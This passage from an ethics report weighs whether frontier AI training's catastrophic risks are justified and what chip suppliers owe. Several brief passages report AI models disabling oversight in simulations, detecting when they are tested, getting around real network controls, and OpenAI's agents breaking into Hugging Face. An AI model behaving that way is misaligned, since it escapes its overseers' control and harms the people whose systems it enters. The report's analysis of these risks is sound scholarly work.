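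Bengio and colleagues identify three conditions for a catastrophic loss of control: AI systems must be able to undermine human control, tend to use that ability, and be in a setting that gives them the opportunity. In their February 2026 report, they judged that the systems of the time lacked the ability. Agents still failed at long tasks, and models had disabled oversight only in simulations. But their evidence stopped in December 2025, and by summer 2026 agents were getting around real controls on real networks. These incidents do not meet all three conditions, but they suggest the February assessment was too optimistic.

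The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make such a weapon. That does not prove the models could. A novice would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, and Bengio and colleagues say it is hard to know how much of an obstacle these still are. Tests are also becoming less informative because models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so a good result may only show how a model behaves during a test.

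No experiment can measure the chance of human extinction, so estimates rely on judgement. The most widely cited survey dates from 2023, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) summarises its results. The 1,321 AI researchers who answered one version of the question gave a median probability of 5% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The mean was 16.2%, because some respondents gave much higher numbers. The same paper reports that people who came to a debate on the subject at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% before it started. People who attend such a debate are not typical, and the question differed slightly, but the gap suggests that the answer depends a lot on who is asked.

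Forecasters tend to worry less about AI than specialists do. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record of predicting ordinary events, gave 2.13%. It isn't clear which group to trust. Superforecasters are good at predicting elections and wars, where they find out within a year or two whether they were right, but nobody has a record of predicting catastrophes on this scale.

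Individuals disagree even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects estimates ranging from under 0.01%, by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It also gives 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, and 10–25% for Amodei. Some warnings have since become more urgent. The researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* covers a similar warning by an Anthropic employee, who was speaking personally and not for the company.

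AI companies may talk this way partly because it makes their products sound powerful, but that doesn't explain why researchers outside the companies say the same. Admitting that its models broke into a stranger's computers is also an unlikely way for a company to advertise them.

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier development. This is closer to a judgment of frontier training than a probability alone is. But a researcher can want to go slower without thinking that the training does more harm than good. They may expect the same benefits a few years later, with less danger.

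### Slower and more manageable effects

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and that its abilities will keep improving quickly. All three contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so they know the arguments for worrying about AI. They argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend less on what models can do than on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check, which models do very well, and open-ended tasks, which models do much worse. They take seriously the idea that AI may automate AI research, but do not assume that superintelligence would follow. They recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient, meaning better able to absorb attacks and failures.

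If they are right, catastrophe is less likely, because people will have time to notice problems and fix them. A hospital that takes five years to adopt a new system can learn from the mistakes of hospitals that moved first. And a model that is very good at checkable problems but poor at open-ended ones would struggle to take over the world, because that is an extremely open-ended task.

But slow institutions also delay the benefits. If a hospital takes five years to adopt the system, its patients wait five years for the help. They still benefit eventually, so delaying both the benefits and the harms favours the optimists on balance. A more serious problem is that some dangers don't depend on institutions adopting AI. A terrorist can use a copied model without any institution's approval, and OpenAI's agents could break into Hugging Face whether or not it had adopted any AI. Resilience helps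 against these dangers too, but only if people build it in time, and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan themselves call it the most neglected defence.

Bengio and colleagues also describe more sceptical experts, who think that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour early. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts and found that many of them, though highly skilled in machine learning, had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. We can't tell from the survey whether reading more about AI safety would make the sceptics worry more, because people who already worry about AI are the most likely to read about it.

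On most of these estimates, frontier training will probably not end in catastrophe. Even at 16% or 25%, disaster is much less likely than not. Whether the outcome is then good depends on other things, such as the effect on jobs, which economists disagree about. But given how useful the models already are, it seems reasonable to expect that the world will probably be better off, though people like Yampolskiy disagree.

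### How large the benefits would have to be

A probably good outcome can still be a bad gamble, and the opening example gives a way to see how good the prize must be. If the chance of catastrophe is *p* and it would kill 8 billion people, the gains break even when they are worth

8 billion × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

lives. The table applies this to some of the estimates above, and to one from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Its users' mean estimate for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5% in March 2026, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025).

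| Whose estimate | Chance of catastrophe from AI | Lives the gains must be worth |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | under 0.01% | under 0.8 million |
| Metaculus users, 2026 | about 3% | about 250 million |
| AI researchers, 2023 (median) | 5% | about 420 million |
| AI researchers, 2023 (mean) | 16.2% | about 1.5 billion |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | 890 million to 2.7 billion |

These figures are rough. The survey question included permanent loss of power, which some people might survive, so the table overstates the loss there. But the table also leaves out everyone who would have been born later, and for those who think future generations count, that omission matters more than everything else in the calculation. The estimates cover different periods, and they concern AI as a whole, so the risk added by one training run or one chip would have to be worked out separately.

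About 60 million people die each year worldwide, so 420 million lives is roughly seven years of deaths from all causes. No benefit of AI measured so far comes close. Fewer diagnostic errors in Nairobi are well worth having, but neither they nor any number of faster programmers would justify a 5% chance of extinction. AI would have to do something like defeat most major diseases or lift a large part of humanity out of poverty to justify that risk.

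Frontier training might be mostly beneficial. Amodei and others expect AI to compress decades of medical progress into a few years, and if that happens the gains could reach hundreds of millions of lives. But this is a forecast about what future models will do, and so is the catastrophe. People sometimes dismiss the catastrophe as speculation while treating the cures as certain. Without the speculative effects, frontier training looks clearly beneficial, because the measured benefits are real and no catastrophe has happened. But an assessment that includes future cures must also include the possible catastrophe, and the answer then depends on numbers that nobody knows.

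Defenders could add that AI may protect humanity against other threats, such as pandemics and nuclear war. This is a good argument, but the Metaculus figures limit how large that benefit could be. If AI accounts for 3 of the 5 percentage points, everything else accounts for only 2, so an AI that eliminated every other danger would still add more risk of extinction than it removed. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimates imply the same. He puts the total at one in six, of which AI contributes about 10 percentage points and everything else less than 7.

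*The Economics of p(doom)* examines what chance of catastrophe a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster economic growth. This framing is useful because it requires people to state what they would trade. Someone who accepts LeCun's low estimate of the risk can think frontier training worthwhile even if its benefits are modest, but someone who accepts the researchers' median estimate has to expect it to transform medicine or the economy. The evidence does not show whether the expected value of frontier training is positive or negative.

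### Benefits without a more capable model

A supplier deciding whether to support the next training run should consider what the next model adds, since existing models will remain either way. The comparison so far has instead been between AI as a whole and no AI at all.

The clinics in the Nairobi study used GPT-4o, which dates from 2024 and is now far behind the frontier. If every developer stopped frontier training, those clinics could keep using it, and thousands of others that have never tried anything like it could start. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but that the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Bringing existing models to more people in those regions could do a great deal of good without making any model more dangerous.

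Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's argument also supports this conclusion, perhaps more than they intended. If the bottleneck is how quickly organisations learn to use AI, then much of the value of existing models is still unused, and a better model will not help much until organisations catch up.

However, GPT-4o was a frontier model when OpenAI trained it. Stopping frontier training in 2022, on the grounds that existing models were good enough, would have prevented the benefits in Nairobi. Stopping it now may also prevent future benefits, and it is hard to predict how people will use a better model. So frontier training adds something, even if most of today's users would hardly notice if it stopped.

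Narrower models could provide some of what is missing. AlphaFold 3, for example, predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules, which is useful for designing drugs. A model limited to biology can't do things like break into computers, so it avoids most of the danger of people losing control of it. It could still be misused, since a tool for designing helpful molecules may also help with harmful ones. Bengio and colleagues also mention research that tries to separate the ability to predict from the ability to act. If this works, scientists could have a system that answers hard questions but pursues no goals of its own. They would lose the convenience of an agent that runs the whole project for them, which is a large part of what developers now sell.

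Developers can also improve a model without training a bigger one, and many recent gains have come from post-training and from letting a model do more computation before it answers. These techniques bring benefits, but they also push the frontier, because they improve a model's general abilities, including the dangerous ones. Both the benefits and the dangers depend on how capable the finished model is, whichever stage of training made it so.

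Computer security is probably the clearest case of a benefit that depends on frontier training, because the newest model finds flaws that an older one would miss. But defenders need the newest model partly because attackers will soon have something as good. OpenAI expects many other models, including ones that anybody can download, to reach the abilities that its agents displayed in July. Some of the benefit to defenders is therefore protection from a danger that frontier training creates. Part of the benefit would remain without that danger, because the flaws were already there and a patient human attacker might have found them.

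Advanced medical research may be another case. If the next model would bring a cure forward by two years, waiting would mean the deaths of people whom the cure could have saved in that time. A critic who wants developers to rely on existing models has to accept those deaths, just as a defender has to accept the risk. But the critic can fairly ask for evidence that the cure needs a more capable general model, since a narrower model or better use of an existing one might be enough.

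The next frontier training run has a lower expected value than AI as a whole, because much of AI's benefit is available without the run and most of the added danger comes from new abilities. Nobody knows how much lower, since the benefits that require frontier models could turn out to be the largest.

### Military contracts

Frontier developers also work for armed forces. In 2025, the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. These contracts are small for the industry. Anthropic's full contract would have paid for about 2% of the computing bill that Downing reported for the first half of 2026.

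A small share of revenue does not show that military work is unimportant, though. If a chemical company made 98% of its money from fertiliser and 2% from nerve gas, people would rightly care about the 2%. The important question is how the army uses the model. A model that translates documents or orders spare parts supports an army as a bakery does. One that helps choose whom to attack contributes directly to the violence, and its usefulness depends on people getting hurt, as a rifle's does. In that part of the work, harm is a means rather than a side effect, just as it is with arms.

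This doesn't automatically make the work wrong. If Christensen is right that some arms sales are legitimate, a model that helps a democracy deter an attack might count as a benefit. But if a model helps a government bomb people it has no right to bomb, that is a harm, and the chip supplier is then much closer to an arms seller than the rest of the developer's business would suggest.

Military work could also make a catastrophe more likely. Bengio and colleagues point out that the danger from an uncontrolled AI system depends on the importance of the systems it is connected to and what it is permitted to do. Armed forces have good reasons to connect AI to important systems and give it broad permissions, because an enemy may be doing the same. A government that fears falling behind may also press developers to hurry. A military contract can therefore add to the risk even if it never leads to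 violence, and its small share of a developer's income is a poor guide to how much risk it adds.

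## Whether the developer may impose the risk

Suppose a factory pollutes the air around it. The country gains more from the factory than it loses in damaged health, but the people next door breathe most of the pollution and get only a small share of the money. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson uses a case like this in *Seven Myths of Risk* (2000) to argue that an activity can do more good than harm overall and still wrong the people it endangers.

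Even if frontier training has positive expected value, developers might have no right to expose everyone to the risk. The comparison between chip suppliers and arms sellers depends on whether they have that right, because a supplier can be complicit only if the developer is doing something wrong.

Developers may have acted wrongly even though no catastrophe has happened so far. *A unificationist approach to wrongful pure risking* (Maheshwari, 2024) describes a man called Bill who finds Joe asleep, puts a gun to his head and pulls the trigger for fun. The gun has a one in six chance of firing, but it doesn't fire. Almost everyone agrees that Bill acted wrongly, but philosophers disagree about why. Some think the risk itself harmed Joe, by frustrating his wish not to face it. Others think Bill took away some of Joe's safe options, or had Joe in his power. Maheshwari prefers a simpler explanation,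 that risking Joe's death is wrong because killing him is wrong.

Almost everything people do carries some small risk of killing somebody, though, so a ban on all such risks would forbid even driving to work. Maheshwari therefore treats the risk as a reason against acting that other reasons can outweigh, as the benefits of driving seem to. Philosophers have proposed several tests for when a risk is acceptable, and these tests give different answers about frontier training.

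### What the law settles

Frontier training is legal, but that is weaker evidence that its risks are acceptable than it would be in an older industry. When a regulator approves a new drug after studying its trials, people have some reason to think the drug's risks are acceptable. Governments have barely begun to make that judgement about frontier AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved the problem of deciding what level of risk from these systems is acceptable. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, describes the mechanisms for holding anyone to account as "nascent or absent". The AI OVERWATCH Act would control where chips go but would not control what American companies train with them.

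A fuller set of laws would still rest on somebody's moral judgement. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) argues that people who favour regulating AI by its level of risk seldom admit this, although any such rule implies a view about how much harm is acceptable. The European Union's AI Act, for example, defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. This definition leaves out who bears the risk and whether they agreed to it, which is what the factory's neighbours would complain about.

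Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), in *Ethical risk for AI*, distinguish legal risk, the chance of being sued or breaking a rule, from the chance of failing in one's duties to other people. A firm can avoid legal risk and still fail in those duties, as sellers of leaded petrol did for decades.

Legality does settle some things. A developer is not a criminal, other firms may make contracts with it, and people who object should normally turn to politics rather than sabotage. If a legislature had openly debated the risk of catastrophe and voted to accept it, that would also matter, since it would be a kind of consent.

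### Adding up the gains and losses

Under the expected value test, a developer may go ahead if doing so has a higher expected value than holding back. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) gives the example of a taxi ride in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. You are in the back seat with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. No sane passenger would agree. Someone with forty years left to live would give up nearly five months of life, on average, to save five minutes.

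Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI and was then about to release GPT-5. He sees three differences and thinks they all count against Altman: nobody knows the probability of catastrophe from a new model, the stakes are far higher, and the driver at least asks his passengers.

The taxi analogy is weakest in its comparison of stakes. It deliberately makes the benefit trivial, a saving of five minutes, whereas a model that helped cure a common cancer would give many people years of life. Even jumping the gap might be reasonable if a dying passenger had to get to hospital. So the analogy shows that a 1% risk of death is too much for a small convenience, which few defenders of frontier training would deny. Like Joe's survival, the absence of a catastrophe after GPT-5's release doesn't show that the risk was justified.

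Häggström also calculates the expected deaths from a much smaller risk. If a release has a one in a million chance of killing 8 billion people, it kills 8,000 on average, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for one product. The average rises to 10 billion if he includes the 10 quadrillion people who might live on Earth in future, an estimate he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Häggström takes the 8,000 figure seriously but does not treat it as decisive. Philosophers have long argued about whether it makes sense to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses, because the method can make almost any precaution look compulsory. For example, people cross streets even though doing so has some minute chance of setting off a chain of events that ends in a world war.

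*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* reaches a more permissive conclusion, that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. It also finds that selfish actors who care about their own survival should accept even larger risks. That is a reason not to leave the calculation to developers, who stand to gain more than most people if the gamble succeeds.

Hansson objects that the test disregards persons. In his entry on risk in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he imagines a choice between exposing one person to a 90% chance of death and exposing a hundred people to a 1% chance each. The first option has 0.9 expected deaths and the second has 1, so someone who minimises expected deaths must expose the one person. Many people would think it fairer to spread the risk. The test also leaves no room for extra caution about disasters. According to the test, it is a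 mistake to prefer a 1 in 1,000 chance of one death to a 1 in 100,000 chance of fifty deaths, though the preference seems reasonable enough.

The complaint about fairness applies less to extinction than to the factory, because AI company executives would die with everyone else. The complaint about caution applies more, because extinction is the largest disaster. If people may reasonably go out of their way to avoid large disasters, a developer needs to show more than a slightly positive expected value before risking extinction.

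### Asking the people at risk

A bigger benefit does not settle the question the driver asks his passengers in the taxi story. Under the consent test, a developer may impose a risk only on people who agree to it. Frontier developers clearly fail this test. Their users accept terms of service, but people who have never used a chatbot face the same chance of dying in an AI catastrophe as people who use one every day, and neither group can opt out.

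Almost every large project would also fail a requirement that everyone it puts at risk must consent. According to Häggström, Hansson argued in *Informed Consent Out of Context* (2006) that doctors' rules about consent do not carry over to engineering. Giving each person the right to refuse would let anyone stop a railway, a power station or a vaccination campaign, but without that right it's misleading to call the arrangement informed consent. In his encyclopedia entry, Hansson says that requiring everyone's agreement would produce "a society of stalemates", in which any resident could forbid the others to drive through town.

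Some philosophers replace actual consent with the consent people would give if they chose the rules of society without knowing their own place in it. John Rawls thought they would choose rules that make the worst position as good as possible. John Harsanyi thought they would maximise expected utility, which again requires adding up gains and losses. Rawls's rule does not clearly forbid every chance of extinction, because a world without frontier AI also contains people who die young of diseases it might have cured, and for them that is as bad as dying in a catastrophe. Hansson doubts that the exercise helps at all, because people facing a real risk know who they are.

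Häggström accepts Hansson's point about vetoes and asks for a weaker condition, democratic consent, given through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In a later essay, *Full speed ahead!*, he proposes requiring the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. No developer has such consent, and Häggström cites polls suggesting that most people in the West would like AI development to slow down.

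Nobody required a worldwide majority to approve electricity or the internet, but their inventors did not believe these technologies had a sizeable chance of killing everybody, whereas Amodei believes AI does. National votes would be more practical, though an American vote could not give consent on behalf of people in Brazil. The demand for democratic approval therefore seems right in principle. Frontier training does not have that approval now but could one day get it.

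### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson's own proposal starts from a right not to be put at risk by other people. Others may override this right if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. His standard example is cars: we endanger each other by driving, but we are both better off than if neither of us could drive. The risks and benefits need not be of the same kind. A person who never drives may still benefit from ambulances and well-stocked shops.

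The developer therefore has to justify exposing a particular person, whom Hansson calls Ms Smith, as well as showing that the risk is worth taking for humanity. Suppose she is a farmer in Malawi. She imposes no comparable danger on OpenAI's staff, so the justification depends on what benefits she receives. If frontier models lead to a malaria vaccine that reaches her village, she may be better off overall. If they mostly speed up office work in rich countries, she bears a risk of death and gets very little in return.

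Douglas and colleagues add that it matters who decides. They distinguish between people who decide on a risk, people who benefit from it and people exposed to it. The head of a frontier developer is in all three positions, while Ms Smith is exposed, may benefit and has no say. In their view, this puts her at risk of domination, because her safety depends on choices she can't influence. The head of the company would die in the same catastrophe, which shows he is sincere but gives him no authority over her, just as being in the car himself doesn't entitle the taxi driver to jump the bridge.

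To apply Hansson's test, one still has to know how likely the catastrophe is and how good the cures will be, because otherwise one can't tell whether the system works to Ms Smith's advantage. But the test also makes the distribution of benefits a condition of taking the risk. A developer could therefore improve its case by making medical uses cheap in poor countries, even if nobody ever agreed on the probabilities.

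### Justifying the risk to each person

Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, also refuse to add up benefits across people. They hold that an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. On this view, killing Bob to spare ten million people a slight discomfort is wrong, because Bob's objection is far stronger than any one of theirs, and their objections cannot be added together.

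Contractualists disagree about when people may impose risks on others. Endörfer (2025) illustrates the disagreement in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* with a case about air travel. Ten million people live under flight paths and never fly. Each has a one in a million chance of serious injury from falling debris, so about ten of them will be injured. Ex ante contractualists allow the flights because they judge the risk beforehand, when each person can object only to a tiny chance of injury. Ex post contractualists look at the expected outcome, in which someone has lost an arm so that others could go on holiday. They forbid the flights because that person's objection is stronger than any passenger's objection to a ban.

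An extinction risk is different because extinction would kill everyone. A 5% chance of it gives each person a 5% chance of death, which is 50,000 times the danger from debris. A contractualist who allows air travel on ex ante grounds can therefore still object to frontier training. A healthy girl of ten with seventy years ahead of her would lose three and a half years on average from a 5% risk, less whatever she gains from AI. A man who will soon die unless AI produces a cure could object to stopping. If AI has a 10% chance of saving him and would give him twenty more years, he would lose two years on average if training stopped, so her objection is stronger. If the chance is 20%, he would lose four years, and his objection is stronger.

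The ex post view is strict about aeroplanes but surprisingly lenient here. Endörfer counts a harm as foreseeable when it is almost certain that at least one person will suffer it. Somebody under the flight paths will lose an arm, but if the risk of extinction is 5%, probably nobody will die that way. He allows that ex post contractualists might then discount the harm by its improbability, as their rivals do. A theory that forbids air travel but permits a 5% risk of killing everyone is surely mistaken. The verdict would change if the practice continued for so long that a catastrophe became nearly certain.

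Both camps face other objections. In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) imagines a villain with twenty-six hostages in glass boxes. You must choose whether he shoots at one box, whose ordinary glass will not stop the bullet, or at the other twenty-five, whose thick glass will stop the bullets but shatter and leave the hostages with lasting but fairly minor scars. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists say you should spare her. If the boxes are opaque, the ex ante view implies that you should let the villain shoot at the weak box, since each hostage then has only a small chance of dying and a large chance of escaping without scars. Rüger thinks it absurd that someone should die because the glass is opaque.

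His objection applies mainly to catastrophes short of extinction. An engineered pandemic would kill some people and spare others, and the ex ante view makes that risk easier to justify simply because nobody knows yet who the victims will be. With extinction, the victims are known in advance because everyone would die.

Some philosophers have tried to repair these theories. Tomi Francis argues that we should sometimes prevent a small risk of serious harm to very many people instead of preventing certain harm of the same kind to a few. That would strengthen the girl's claim against the dying man's, because a great many people share her position. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, counts both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live under. On his view, the public could have a complaint against developers even if nothing goes wrong.

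### Rights and compensation

In 1974, Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of death would violate a right not to be killed, and he saw no easy answer. One partial answer is that people may run risky but useful businesses as long as they compensate anyone they hurt.

Endörfer applies this to Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses his left arm to falling debris. Most people think Jeb has a claim to compensation for the arm. Endörfer argues that the ex ante view cannot explain this, because on that view Jeb can complain only about the one-in-a-million chance of losing it, and so would be owed roughly one millionth of what it was worth. He calls this the callousness objection. He also discusses the philosopher Yunmeng Cai's principle that nobody may impose a risk without guaranteeing compensation that reasonably reduces the victims' loss.

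No developer could guarantee compensation for extinction. A company can't fully compensate anybody for their own death, but after an ordinary accident it can support the victim's children, and a court can make it do so. Extinction would leave no children to support, and no company or court. So on Cai's principle, nobody may impose any real risk of extinction. Compensation remains possible for smaller harms, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

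Developers could pay people in advance for bearing the risk. Suppose a life is worth $1 million, which is low by rich-country standards. For a 1% risk of death, developers would then owe each person $10,000, or $80 trillion for the whole world, which no company could afford. Cheap or free AI might count as payment in kind, but it would have to be worth a great deal to each person. Endörfer's objection would also still apply, since the payment covers the chance of dying and not the death.

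The principle forbids too much. If every chance of an uncompensated catastrophe violated people's rights, crossing a street would violate them. Anyone who relies on compensation therefore needs a level below which a risk of extinction doesn't count.

### A limit on acceptable risk

Most people believe that one may impose a risk on others if its probability is below some limit. *Risk Ethics* says that a driver may not drive in a way that has a 1 in 10 chance of hitting a pedestrian, but may if the chance is 1 in a billion. Häggström applies the same thought to AI. If GPT-5 had a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of ending civilisation, he would see no reason for concern, so the limit must be higher than that.

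In 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed that each person has a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction they would accept in return for the benefits of AI. He put his own at 2%, and defended it by arguing that humanity faces many other threats and that AI might save us from them. Häggström declines to name his own figure, but says it is far below the present risk, which he thinks is well above 10%.

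Aaronson's 2% was for the continued development of AI as a whole. Häggström warns against applying it to each release separately, because the risks accumulate. If each release has a 2% chance of ending the world, the chance that at least one of *n* releases does so is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

If each release carries an independent 2% risk, the total risk is about 18% after ten releases and passes one half at the thirty-fifth. Several companies release new models every year, so thirty-five releases do not take long. To keep the total at 2% over thirty-five releases, the risk from each would have to be below about 1 in 1,700.

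The calculation assumes that each release still carries a 2% risk after the world has survived the earlier ones, which may be too pessimistic. If nobody knows whether current safety methods work, each harmless release is some evidence that they do, so the next one looks safer. In the extreme case, where the methods either work for every model or fail on the first, the total risk is 2%. But newer models can do things that older ones couldn't, so a good safety record with weak models is little evidence that strong ones are safe. The truth is probably between these two cases, with a total risk well above 2%.

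*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* raises a difficulty with measuring marginal risk, as some developers do. Marginal risk is the danger that a model adds to what is already available, so a hundred models could each add very little while the total danger kept rising. A limit therefore has to apply to the whole industry, and no single company can enforce it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes thresholds for misuse, malfunctions and failures that set off other failures, but somebody still has to add up the results across companies.

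Nozick doubted risk thresholds because moral tradition has nothing like them for harms that are certain. Stealing a pin violates the owner's rights, however little the pin is worth, so it's hard to see why a small enough chance of killing somebody wouldn't violate that person's rights. A threshold may be a practical necessity without any deep justification, in which case the choice between 2% and one in a million will look arbitrary.

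It's also difficult to apply a limit to a probability that nobody knows. Häggström answers that developers must show convincingly, before release, that the risk is small. He considers the Manhattan Project a bad precedent. Three of its physicists studied whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and thought it very unlikely, but called further work "highly desirable". The project went ahead with its first test in 1945 anyway. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI concluded that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, and it released the model while likewise calling for further research.

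Häggström argues that present tests can't meet his standard. Testers can never try every situation, a clever model may hide what it can do, and the developer has to run the model to test it, which is itself risky. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during such a test, a danger that may have seemed far-fetched in 2025.

### The cost of waiting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that holding back, which this report has so far treated as the safe choice, is not safe. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly of diseases and ageing that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, might be able to cure. He compares building one to risky heart surgery rather than Russian roulette, because the patient may die in the operation but will die of the disease without it.

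His simplest model compares building superintelligence at once with never building it. Without it, the average person has about forty years left. With it, he supposes, medicine would give everyone the death rate of a healthy twenty-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, people gain on average when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

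which is true for any *x* below about 97%. That figure depends heavily on a cure for ageing. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life from forty years to sixty, the same reasoning would give a limit of 33%.

In Bostrom's later models, developers can wait while safety research reduces the risk. Launching immediately is usually best if the initial risk is low, but if it is higher, the best delay is typically a few years. Waiting does little good if safety research hardly progresses, and a short wait is enough if it progresses very fast. He often favours rapid development followed by a brief pause before full deployment, because researchers can learn most about a system once they have it to study. In reply to the argument from fairness, he says that giving extra weight to the worst off usually favours going faster, because old, sick and poor people have less to lose and more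 to gain.

This is the best available defence of frontier training, and it shows that critics can't treat delay as harmless. But a surgeon has her patient's consent, and developers lack the consent of the people they put at risk. A surgeon who operated on a whole town in its sleep would wrong everyone who hadn't agreed, even if the operation was in their interest. Häggström makes the same complaint about Bostrom's paper, which he says contains "not a word about consent". He also doubts that most people would trade a sizeable chance of dying in 2030 for a chance to live a thousand years, and he thinks it would be paternalistic to make the trade for them.

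Bostrom's models also leave out the people who would never be born if humanity went extinct. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not endorse this restriction all things considered. He also says in the paper that it doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

A pause can be worthwhile even if we count only people now alive. At 170,000 deaths a day, a year's delay would lose at most about 62 million lives, or 0.8% of the world's population. A one-year pause would therefore save lives on average if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. Bostrom's models assume a higher death rate of about one in forty people each year, which would raise the threshold to about 2.5 points. Nobody knows whether a year of safety research would achieve either reduction. But those who put the total risk at 10% or more should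 find it easy to believe that some years of waiting would be worthwhile. The plan to build quickly and pause before deployment also looks less safe since the break-in at Hugging Face.

Developers can also argue that if they stopped, less careful people would carry on. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could backfire, along with secret programmes, a shift of AI work to the military, and a build-up of computing power that leads to a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ends. If a careful developer makes the whole industry safer by staying in it, its training may reduce the total risk, and it would be odd to condemn it for endangering people.

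But every developer can believe this about itself. According to Häggström, the founders of OpenAI did not trust DeepMind, which had set out to build superintelligence for the good of humanity, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI later did not trust OpenAI. Each new company may have meant to make things safer, but the result was a race between four. Häggström says this reasoning explains the companies' behaviour but does not excuse it. It could still excuse a developer that does measurably more than its rivals on safety and supports rules binding all of them, itself included. It can't excuse the race as a whole, because if all the developers stopped together, none would have to worry about a less careful rival.

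### Which tests frontier training passes

| Test | Frontier training passes if | How it fares in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | the average gain exceeds the average loss | unknown |
| Everyone's consent | nobody at risk refuses | fails, like most large projects |
| Democratic consent | a well-informed majority approves | fails, as nobody has held such a vote |
| Fair exchange | each person at risk can expect to gain from the system as a whole | doubtful, especially for people in poor countries |
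| Justification to each person, beforehand | nobody expects to lose more than others would lose from stopping | depends on the risk and on who gets the cures |
| Justification to each person, by the expected outcome | no severe harm is nearly certain | one run may pass on catastrophe, a long series fails |
| Compensation | the developer can make amends for the harm | fails for extinction, unless the risk is negligible |
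| A 2% limit for AI as a whole | the total risk stays below the limit | fails on most published estimates, passes on LeCun's |

These answers depend more on the size of the risk than on the choice of moral theory. Someone who shares Yann LeCun's view that the chance of catastrophe is below 0.01% can defend frontier training on nearly every test except consent, and could add that we rarely demand consent for risks so small. Someone who puts the chance at 5% needs to point to a benefit something like the end of ageing that Bostrom hopes for, and also has to explain why developers may make that bet for everyone else. Häggström, who thinks the risk is higher still, concludes that what the leading companies are doing is morally impermissible.

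That conclusion seems more likely right than wrong for the race as a whole. Nobody has shown the risk to be small, the people at risk have not agreed to it, and they could get many of the benefits from existing models. Some training runs may still be permissible. A run that adds a one in a million chance of catastrophe may be no worse than other things we allow, and a run meant mainly to make models safer may reduce the danger. The case against the developers is serious but not certain, so their suppliers have to decide what to do without being sure whether their customers are in the wrong.

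## How much responsibility passes to the supplier

Suppose a man lends his car to a friend who is obviously drunk, and the friend gets home without hitting anyone. The lender has still done something wrong, because he helped his friend drive drunk. Lending the car to a paramedic whose ambulance had broken down on the way to a heart attack patient would have been a good deed, even though a paramedic in a hurry might also hit someone. Whether he should lend the car depends largely on what the borrower will do with it.

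A supplier's responsibility depends on its customer in much the same way. Nobody knows for certain whether frontier developers act wrongly, so we have to work out the supplier's responsibility for each possible answer.

### If the training is permissible, wrongful or uncertain

If frontier training is permissible, the supplier is not complicit in a wrong by supporting it. This would be true even if the training led to a catastrophe, because a justified risk can still turn out badly. The supplier might still do wrong itself, for example by ignoring theft from its data centre.

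If the training wrongly exposes people to catastrophic risk, the supplier can be complicit before any catastrophe happens. Bill wronged Joe by pulling the trigger while Joe slept, even though the gun did not fire, and anyone who had handed Bill the gun for that purpose would share in the wrong. A supplier therefore cannot defend itself by pointing out that nobody has died yet. Critics who warn that suppliers may one day share the blame for deaths also place the wrong too late, because on their own view it happens when the developer takes the risk.

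In reality, the supplier cannot tell whether the customer's activity is mostly beneficial. It therefore takes a moral risk, like someone who buys an expensive bicycle from a stranger for a tenth of its price. The buyer may have found a bargain or may have paid a thief. Most people would say the buyer should at least ask some questions, because the suspicion is reasonable and asking is easy.

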